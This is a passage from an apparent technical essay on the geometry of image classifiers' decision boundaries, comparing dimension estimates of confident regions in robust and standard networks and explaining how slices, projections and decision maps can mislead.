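Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. The table gives averages over the classes, except in the second row, which gives the range across them.

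| | Robust accuracy | Participation ratio | Two nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0% | about 3,000 | at least 500 |
| An early robust network | 43% | 1,397 to 3,016 | at least 295 to 470 |
| Most robust networks | above 70% | about 250 | about 150 |
| Photographs of one class | – | about 10 | 20 to 24 |

Both estimates tended to fall as robust accuracy rose, although nobody had trained the networks to lower them. Individual classes follow this trend only loosely. The network with 43% robust accuracy has a participation ratio of 1,397 for dogs but 3,016 for frogs, about the same as a standard network's.

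Samples from nearly all the regions look like noise. The exceptions come from the classes with the lowest dimension estimates in the most robust networks. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, noise pushed towards horse, dog or deer turned into recognisable animals, and these classes had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. In a network with 60% robust accuracy, only the dog and horse samples were recognisable, and these classes had participation ratios of 307 and 289. None of the samples from the network with 43% robust accuracy were recognisable.

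Samples from the robust networks' regions still differ from photographs in other ways. The main directions in which they vary match those of photographs only slightly better than chance. They have more large-scale structure than a standard network's samples, but less than photographs do.

The photographs that Salvatore and colleagues use are too narrow a stand-in for all the images a person would recognise as members of a class. A person would still see a cat after someone added faint noise to every pixel, so the images people call cats vary in all 3,072 dimensions. The gap between 10 and 3,000 is therefore partly due to the difference between photographs and all the images people would recognise. This objection doesn't affect the comparison between robust and standard networks.

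### ImageNet and CLIP

The pattern also appears in larger images. On nine ImageNet classes, a standard ResNet-50 had participation ratios above 130,000 out of 150,528 dimensions, compared with about 20 for photographs. The ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, and samples from the more robust networks began to show textures and parts of objects.

Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a written description. The participation ratio was above 135,000 for descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom" and about the same for a string of random letters. With CIFAR-sized inputs, it was about 2,650 for both cats and trucks.

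However, the region sampled in the CLIP comparison contains only images with a match score of at least 0.6, while photographs typically score only about 0.3 on short descriptions, barely above the 0.25 for white noise. The region therefore leaves out most of the photographs it is compared with. Its images were optimised to score far higher than ordinary pictures, so it isn't surprising that they look strange.

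### The ellipsoid model

To explain why a region with more dimensions would be closer to every image, Salvatore and colleagues model the region as a filled ellipsoid of d dimensions, centred on a random point in the cube of D dimensions. They then ask how far another random point is from the ellipsoid.

Along each coordinate, the squared difference between the point and the centre averages 1/6. The ellipsoid has no width in D − d of the directions, so the point must cover the whole difference there, which adds (D − d)/6 to the squared distance. In the other d directions, the point is about √(d/6) from the centre and only has to reach the surface. If we treat the ellipsoid as a sphere whose radius R is the root mean square of its semi-axes, we get

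squared distance ≈ (D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

The researchers drew the semi-axes at random between 6 and 30, which gives the full-dimensional ellipsoid roughly the volume estimated for the standard network's region. R is then about 19.3. For d = 20, the formula gives a squared distance of 509, close to the paper's figure of about 500.

For d = 3,072, the formula gives (22.6 − 19.3)², or about 11, while the paper reports about 50. Computing the exact nearest point on the ellipsoid gives about 52, so the paper's figure probably comes from its simulation. The formula is too low because replacing the ellipsoid with a sphere leaves out the ellipsoid's short axes, along which the outside point sticks out furthest.

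The model supports a narrower claim than the paper makes, which is that extra dimensions bring a region close to everything only if the region is also wide in those dimensions. A ball with all 3,072 dimensions but a radius of 1 has a squared distance of about 468, only 8% less than that of the 20-dimensional ellipsoid. Even a squared distance of 50 means a distance of about 7, more than 60 times the median margin that Paiton and colleagues' data imply for a standard network.

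The researchers measured how far each sample had moved from its starting noise. The squared distance was close to zero for the regions with the highest participation ratios and about 600 for those with the lowest. Two random images have an average squared distance of 512, so the largest distances exceeded what the model allows. These distances are upper bounds because gradient ascent doesn't find the shortest route.

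### How much comes from the starting noise?

Strictly speaking, every confident region has 3,072 dimensions, in robust and standard networks alike. A network's probabilities change continuously with the pixel values, so if it gives an image a probability above 90% for some class, it does the same for every image close enough. The region therefore contains a small 3,072-dimensional ball around each of its points. The two estimates instead measure how a particular set of samples spreads out.

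A region's dimension doesn't measure its volume either. Two classes can't both have a probability above 90% for the same image, so the ten regions don't overlap, and on average each occupies at most a tenth of the cube, although Salvatore and colleagues write that a region of 3,000 dimensions "fills up nearly all of image space". A region can come close to every image without having a large volume, as a stack of thin, widely spread sheets would.

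Both estimates depend heavily on the starting noise. A million samples of pure noise, with no network involved, would have a participation ratio of about 3,063 at CIFAR-10's size and 130,800 at ImageNet's, almost the same as the standard networks' values. Noise also comes close to the networks' lower bounds on the other estimate. A rough calculation for a million noise samples gives a little under 500 at CIFAR-10's size, where the standard network has at least 500, and about 3,500 at ImageNet's, where CLIP has at least 3,450.

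The paper's appendices fit this explanation. In most directions, the variance of a standard network's samples is close to 0.1, similar to the variance of 1/12 (about 0.083) that uniform noise has in every direction. The samples also have the same mix of coarse and fine detail as white noise. A standard network becomes confident after such a small change to the starting noise that its samples are still essentially noise.

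Part of the link between dimension and distance therefore comes from the method, because short pushes guarantee a high estimate of the dimension. If every push had a squared length of 1, the participation ratio would stay above 2,700 whatever the region's real shape, even if all the pushes ran along a single line.

Moving the samples a long way doesn't guarantee that they will fill fewer dimensions, though. Adding the same pattern to every sample would move them all far without changing how they spread. So the fall to about 250 dimensions in the most robust networks and the recognisable animals are real findings about where the search leads.

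The researchers partly checked the effect of the starting point by pushing photographs of other classes towards "truck". The distances were slightly shorter than those from noise, and the two sets were strongly correlated across networks. The researchers didn't report the dimension of these samples. For a standard network, it would probably be close to that of the photographs, because such small pushes would hardly change them. The same region would then have a measured dimension of about 3,000 starting from noise and perhaps 10 starting from photographs.

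The robust networks also raise smaller concerns. Some needed a different search method, with momentum or added noise, before their samples reached 90%. The search failed altogether for two combinations of network and class. The researchers also left out networks with gradient masking, because sampling them would have taken much more computation.

### Cutting the region with random planes

An earlier method, from *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), starts from a training image outside the target class instead of from noise. It then searches for the target class within a random flat subspace through that image. Fort and Ganguli worked on both papers.

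The method relies on the rule that two random flat sets usually meet only if their dimensions add up to at least the dimension of the space. In three dimensions, a random line and a random plane usually cross, but two random lines usually miss each other. If a search typically needs a subspace of d* dimensions to reach a probability of 50%, the region behaves like a flat set of D − d* dimensions, where D is the dimension of image space. Fort and colleagues call D − d* the region's effective dimension, and they use a theorem about random subspaces to extend the rule to sets that aren't flat.

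For a standard ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, every class had an effective dimension above 3,000. This agrees with the later paper's result for standard networks, and the starting noise can't explain it. But contrary to the later paper's trend with robustness, among WideResNets of eleven widths, those with higher effective dimensions were more robust to random noise and to 15 kinds of image corruption. Wider networks and networks trained on more images also had higher dimensions. Training on random labels lowered the dimension. So did averaging the predictions of several networks, even though averaging improved accuracy.

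The two papers are compatible, because Fort and colleagues didn't test any adversarially trained networks, and resisting random noise is much easier than resisting an attack. Still, their results count against treating a low effective dimension as a general sign of a better or more robust network. Running their method on adversarially trained networks would help test the later paper's claim.

The papers also disagree about the participation ratio of the photographs in a single CIFAR-10 class. Fort and colleagues give about 260, which would be about the same as for the most robust networks, while the later figure is about 10. The later figure is more believable, because 260 is inconsistent with another of Fort and colleagues' results. They report that about 98 directions contain 90% of a class's variance, so the participation ratio can be at most 98/0.9², or about 121.

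### From dimension to the boundary's shape

A high effective dimension is not evidence of a complicated boundary, because both methods give almost the highest possible value for a linear classifier, which has the simplest possible boundary. With two classes, the classifier's confident region is everything beyond a flat sheet parallel to the boundary. Any line that isn't parallel to the sheet eventually crosses it, so the random-plane method gives an effective dimension of 3,071. The other method starts from noise. If we ignore the limits on pixel values, each push moves the image along the weights until it reaches the sheet, which removes the variation in one direction and leaves it unchanged in the other 3,071.

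A participation ratio of 250 is harder to get from a flat boundary, because pushes from different starting points have to lead to similar images or spread the samples much more widely in some directions than in others. One possible reason for the low ratio is that the robust network's region is narrow in most directions. Enclosing a region in k dimensions takes at least k + 1 flat pieces, such as the three sides of a triangle or the four faces of a tetrahedron. A region that is narrow in 2,800 directions would need thousands of flat pieces or a surface that curves around it. If so, a lower effective dimension suggests a more complicated boundary overall, even if each piece is flat.

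The ratio can also fall without the region being narrow, if long pushes spread the samples widely along a few hundred directions and leave the original noise in all the others, as in the example with one large variance and a thousand small ones. Salvatore and colleagues report that the samples' variance shrinks in certain directions in robust networks, which suggests that some narrowing occurs, but they don't separate the effect of narrowing from that of wide spreading.

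The edge of a confident region also lies some distance from the decision boundary. Like boundary thickness, this distance depends on how quickly the network's probabilities change, and robust networks tend to be less confident. On ImageNet, they typically give 60% to 70% probability to images they classify correctly, compared with 85% or more for standard networks, and the researchers used a threshold of 80%. An image must therefore move farther past a robust network's boundary to reach the same threshold, which could lower the network's participation ratio even if its boundary had the same shape.

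Finally, the samples start as random noise and most stay far from any photograph, whereas Paiton and colleagues measured curvature near test images and on lines between them. A robust network could have a flat boundary near photographs and still enclose each class tightly in the rest of the cube, where adversarial training had no examples.

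## What can a slice through the boundary show, and how does it mislead?

Most people picture decision boundaries in two dimensions. The Lamarr Institute's blog post *Robust or vulnerable* draws a robust network's boundary as a smooth curve far from the sevens and twos on either side, and a vulnerable network's boundary with spikes that an attacker can exploit. The drawings differ in smoothness and in distance from the data, but a flat boundary can also run close to the data. Spikes are also a doubtful explanation for adversarial examples, since Paiton and colleagues found that the boundary stays close to images throughout large subspaces. Pictures computed from real networks are better evidence than sketches, but they can also mislead.

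### Slices and projections

A slice shows the labels that a classifier gives to the points on a line or plane through image space. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, write a slice through an image x as

V(α₁, α₂) = f(x + α₁u₁ + α₂u₂)

where f gives the label, u₁ and u₂ are directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, and α₁ and α₂ are the distances moved along them. A program computes the label at each point of a grid and colours the point accordingly. If both axes have the same scale, distances in the picture are proportional to l2 distances in image space.

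The boundary has one dimension fewer than the input space, so it normally appears as a curve on a plane and as separate points on a line. Even a line can prove that a boundary bends. Each class of a linear classifier occupies a convex region, so a line that leaves a class can't enter it again. Along the line of Jetley and colleagues' striped pattern, the labels run frog, deer, frog, so the boundary must bend.

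A projection instead flattens points from the whole space onto a plane. For example, dropping the third coordinate puts (0.2, 0.5, 0) and (0.2, 0.5, 1) in the same place, even though they are 1 apart and may have different labels. Paiton and colleagues list this overlap as one problem with projections. The others are that projections distort distances and that we can't work back from a place in the picture to a point in image space.

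### How researchers choose the plane

Warde-Farley and Goodfellow (2016) made plots with an attack direction on one axis and a random perpendicular direction on the other. The plots show how far an attack must go to succeed and whether small changes in the random direction affect the result.

Other slices pass through three chosen images. The arrows from the first image to the other two define the plane. These arrows are rarely at right angles, so to get perpendicular axes we subtract from the second arrow the part that runs along the first, then scale both to length 1. Such a plane shows where the network switches from one photograph's label to another's, but it usually misses the directions in which the boundary is closest. The closest two CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are 2.75 apart, so the boundary could be more than 1 from both along the line between them, whereas a standard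 network's median margin is only about 0.11.

Paiton and colleagues build planes from the adversarial directions found by their search. One picture uses two of these directions to show the regions around a photograph of a dog in a robust network. For a series of pictures of a standard network, they choose the subspace with the largest distance coefficient, so the boundary is unusually far away somewhere between the axes. One axis of each picture is the longest adversarial direction in that subspace, and the other is chosen so that the plane passes through the farthest boundary point they sampled. This series therefore shows the deepest recess found around each image, not a typical view.

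A grid can also miss thin regions. With 500 points across a frame 10 units wide, the points are 0.02 apart, and a sliver narrower than that can fall between them. SplineCam avoids this by calculating exactly where a piecewise linear network's creases and boundary cross the plane. However, an exact drawing of one plane doesn't show the boundary in other planes, and Paiton and colleagues describe SplineCam's planes as "hand-picked".

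### A close boundary can look far away

A random line through a CIFAR-10 image typically meets a flat boundary about 55 times as far away as the boundary's closest point. If the closest point is 0.1 away, that distance is 5.5. About two-thirds of random lines meet the boundary farther away than that, and half meet it more than 8.2 away.

Random planes are hardly better. Only about one in five million would show this boundary within a distance of 1 from the image. The rest would show a single colour within that distance, making the network look perfectly robust.

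Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report that the boundary looks far from the image in most random slices of real networks. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (2023) reports that random noise can also fail to reveal a boundary very close to the data. In Sutton's 2024 slides on the same work, *Adversarial robustness*, the networks were trained to tell pairs of CIFAR-10 classes apart. Adversarial attacks succeeded on about 90% of the test images, while larger random perturbations changed the label of fewer than 3%.

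Like neural networks, linear classifiers resist random noise, and Ortiz-Jiménez et al. take this similarity as a sign that networks have simple boundaries near images. I think this is weak evidence, because a boundary that bends sharply in a few dozen directions would resist random noise almost as well. He et al. argue that small neighbourhoods and low-dimensional subspaces reveal too little, and that researchers should look in more directions and at greater distances.

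The plane that contains the data can be especially misleading. In the earlier linear classifier, the classes sit at −1 and +1 on the one useful coordinate, and the 3,071 others are always zero in the data but have a weight of 0.1 each. On any slice through the data along the useful coordinate and one of the others, the boundary crosses the useful axis at 0, a distance of 1 from either class. Raising all the unused coordinates by 0.003 moves the image by only 0.17, but on the new, parallel slice the boundary crosses at −0.92, just 0.08 from the class at −1. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell draw parallel slices like these above and below the plane that contains their data.

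The choice of direction also affects comparisons between robust and standard networks. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020) measures the margin along a sequence of orthogonal directions. Adversarial training increased it most for high-frequency patterns, which change rapidly from pixel to pixel. In those directions, the standard network's boundary was already much further away than the training perturbations could reach. Slices along these patterns would therefore show a large change, mostly where the standard network was already safe.

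### A bend can disappear or look sharper

The saddle-shaped surface z = xy shows how a slice can hide a bend. A vertical slice along the x-axis, where y = 0, gives the straight line z = 0, and a vertical slice along the y-axis gives another straight line. But along the diagonal y = x, the surface follows the parabola z = x², and along the other diagonal it follows z = −x². Someone who drew only the first two slices would conclude that the surface was flat.

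Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues show the same kind of disagreement in a real network, with four slices through a single image. The boundary looks highly curved in two slices and flat in a third. In the fourth, which uses two random directions, the boundary is very far from the image. All four slices have equal axes, so the differences come from the choice of plane.

A random second axis tends to hide bends in the boundary. Suppose a boundary has a curvature of 1 in 100 directions and zero in the other 2,971. If the first axis of the slice points at the closest boundary point and the second is random, the curve in the picture has an average curvature of only 0.03 at that point. This fits the low curvature that Paiton and colleagues found in random subspaces.

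Slices can also exaggerate bends. A sphere of radius 10 has a curvature of 0.1 everywhere, but a plane that passes 9.95 from its centre cuts it in a circle with a radius and curvature of about 1. In general, the curvature in the picture is the boundary's curvature in the direction of the curve, divided by the length of the unit normal's projection onto the plane. A gentle bend can therefore look sharp when the plane is nearly tangent to the boundary.

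This problem disappears at the boundary point closest to an image if the slice contains the shortest perturbation, because that perturbation meets a smooth boundary at right angles and the normal therefore lies in the slice. Elsewhere, if the line between two classes bends in a slice, the boundary itself must still bend, since a plane cuts a flat boundary in a straight line, but the slice doesn't reliably show how sharp the bend is.

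### Islands may belong to one region

If a region is shaped like a doughnut lying on a table, a vertical slice through its centre shows two separate discs, while a horizontal slice shows a single ring. If we saw only the vertical slice, we might count two regions and conclude that the network had scattered pockets of one class among another.

A slice can prove that two points are in the same connected region, but not that they are in different ones. If two points are in the same patch of colour on a slice, a path within the patch connects them, and that path also exists in image space. Two separate patches of the same class do prove that the class's region isn't convex, because a slice of a convex region is always in one piece.

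Kienitz and colleagues note that a network's decision boundary could theoretically enclose several disconnected regions, but they cite evidence for connected regions from Fawzi and colleagues. In 2018, Fawzi and colleagues searched for paths between images that a standard network gave the same label. Where a straight line left the region, they bent the path to keep it inside. They found paths along which the label never changed and concluded that the regions are connected.

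This is good evidence that separate islands in a slice often join up outside it. It doesn't show that every region is in one piece, because small pockets far from the tested images could go undetected. It also doesn't show whether adversarial training joins regions or splits them, since the networks were standard.

### How the frame changes the picture

Robust networks have larger margins, so a frame that shows a standard network's boundary can miss a robust network's. Suppose we draw a slice that extends 0.5 from each image and includes the direction of the network's shortest adversarial perturbation. In Paiton and colleagues' data, the standard ResNet-50's boundary would appear in the frame for all 100 images, but the robust network's would appear for only 28. The other 72 pictures might be a single colour, and from those we would learn about the margin but not the boundary's shape.

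One remedy is to scale the frame to each network's margin. If the ripples in each boundary were spaced one median margin apart (0.11 for the standard network and 0.84 for the robust one), the robust boundary would be an enlarged copy of the standard one, so a frame nine margins wide would show about nine ripples in each.

But if the ripples were 0.11 apart in both networks, the scaled frame would show nine ripples for the standard network and about 69 for the robust one, so the robust boundary would look far more complicated even though the spacing is the same. It is better to show both frames, because a fixed frame is suitable for comparing bends per unit of distance and a scaled frame for comparing shape relative to the margin.

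Zooming in makes any smooth curve look straight. A boundary with a curvature of 1 departs from a straight line by 0.005 over a distance of 0.1, which is 5% of the distance, but by about 0.5 over a distance of 1, which is about 50%. Two networks whose boundaries have the same curvature can therefore look quite different if the pictures have different scales.

Zooming out can reveal new problems. Bryan Pardo and Patrick O'Reilly's 2022 course slides, also titled *Adversarial Examples*, show a network's boundary for the XOR problem, in which the correct label depends on whether exactly one of two inputs is on. The boundary looks sensible in the first picture, but Pardo and O'Reilly then show two wider views and ask what the network is really learning. The parts of the boundary outside the first frame may not affect any training example, but they affect how the network labels unusual inputs.

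### What decision maps depict

Some visualisation tools try to show a classifier's behaviour across the whole dataset in one picture, called a decision map. DBM, a method developed by Rodrigues and colleagues, first projects the data onto a plane. A neural network then learns an approximate inverse projection, which turns each place on the plane into an artificial data point. The classifier labels these points, and DBM colours each place by its label.

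Wang and Telea (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*, asked which part of the data space these maps show. They tested DBM and two other methods, SDBM and DeepView. They first used 100 flowers from two classes, with three measurements per flower, so they could draw the true boundary in three dimensions and compare it with the maps.

In every case, the artificial points formed a surface that passed through or near the data and cut across the true boundary. The line between two colours on the map showed only where this surface met the boundary. The maps correctly showed that some of the six classifiers tested had smoother boundaries than others. But one classifier, a decision tree, split a class into two disconnected regions, and only DBM's map showed this.

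Wang and Telea couldn't draw the surface for data with more dimensions, so they measured how many directions it spread over locally. They turned a 500 × 500 grid of map pixels back into data points. For each point, they took 120 neighbours around it and counted the directions needed to explain 95% of their variation. The five datasets had between 10 and 784 dimensions.

For DBM and SDBM, the number of local directions was two almost everywhere. DeepView's average was 2.2, with higher values near the data, but when the researchers sampled two of these areas more finely, the values there fell close to two. The higher values probably came from sharp bends in the surface. By the same measure, the MNIST digits spread over about 53 local directions, so a map of them leaves out nearly all the ways they vary.

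Wang and Telea's measurements show that the flat maps made by these three methods depict only a surface, although only two of the datasets were real. The maps might have covered more, they point out, because some mathematical curves and surfaces fold so densely that they fill spaces of higher dimension.

The shape of a decision map's surface can distort how the boundary looks, a problem that flat slices don't have. Suppose a map places the point (x, y) at (x, y, sin x) in a three-dimensional space. If the true boundary is the flat sheet y = z, it appears on the map as the wavy curve y = sin x. If the true boundary is the wavy surface z = y + sin x, it appears as the straight line y = 0. The shape of the line on a decision map is therefore not evidence of whether the boundary is curved or flat.

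This also limits a test that a reader proposed in the comments on *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, where the discussion is about whether natural categories have smooth borders at all, rather than how to read slices. The reader suspects that many don't, and compares them to the pattern made by Newton's method, which solves an equation by improving a guess step by step. If we colour each starting guess by the solution it leads to, the borders between the colours can be fractal, meaning that they show more detail at every magnification. Another commenter replied that a machine can learn a boundary even if it isn't smooth.

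To test the idea, the first commenter suggested blending three text prompts, "a horse", "a salad bowl" and "a mountain", in different proportions. An image generator would make a picture from each blend, always starting from the same noise, and a classifier would label the pictures. A chart of the labels would look like a slice through three images, but the generator would turn the flat plane of blends into a curved surface in image space. Complicated borders on the chart could therefore come from the generator, the classifier or both. A plane directly through the three pictures would remove the generator's effect, but most points on it would be overlapping mixtures of a horse, a bowl and a mountain.

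### Comparing two networks fairly

A fair comparison should choose the directions in the same way for both networks. If we find an adversarial direction for the standard network and draw both boundaries on a plane containing it, the robust network will probably look safer than it is, because its own weak directions are different. If we draw each network's boundary on its own adversarial plane, the pictures show comparable weaknesses but different parts of image space. Drawing both boundaries on both planes shows which differences depend on the choice of plane.

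Both axes also need the same scale. If a square picture covers 10 units horizontally but only 1 vertically, a boundary that rises at 45 degrees in image space appears to rise at 84 degrees, and a circle appears as a tall ellipse with sharply curved ends.

The picture should also mark where pixel values leave the range from 0 to 1, as Paiton and colleagues do by shading the areas outside it, because the boundary there doesn't affect valid images. Much of a random slice can lie outside the range, even close to the image. If ten of an image's pixel values are exactly 0 or 1, a random direction has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of keeping all ten in range. MNIST images have hundreds of such values, so nearly every random direction leaves the range immediately.

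A few pictures can't represent thousands of images. If the boundary is strongly curved near 5% of the images, six randomly chosen images will miss them all 74% of the time. Researchers would need 59 images for a 95% chance of including at least one. A single CIFAR-10 image has about 4.7 million planes that each vary two of its pixel values, so researchers should fix a rule for choosing planes before they look at the pictures.

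They should also report measurements from many images alongside the pictures, including the margin, the principal curvatures and the product of margin and curvature. The average curvature alone can hide bending because curvatures of opposite sign cancel. At the centre of the saddle z = xy, for example, the principal curvatures are +1 and −1, so their average is zero even though the surface bends. Paiton and colleagues found both positive and negative curvatures at every boundary point they measured in real networks. Averaging the absolute values of the curvatures would prevent this cancellation.
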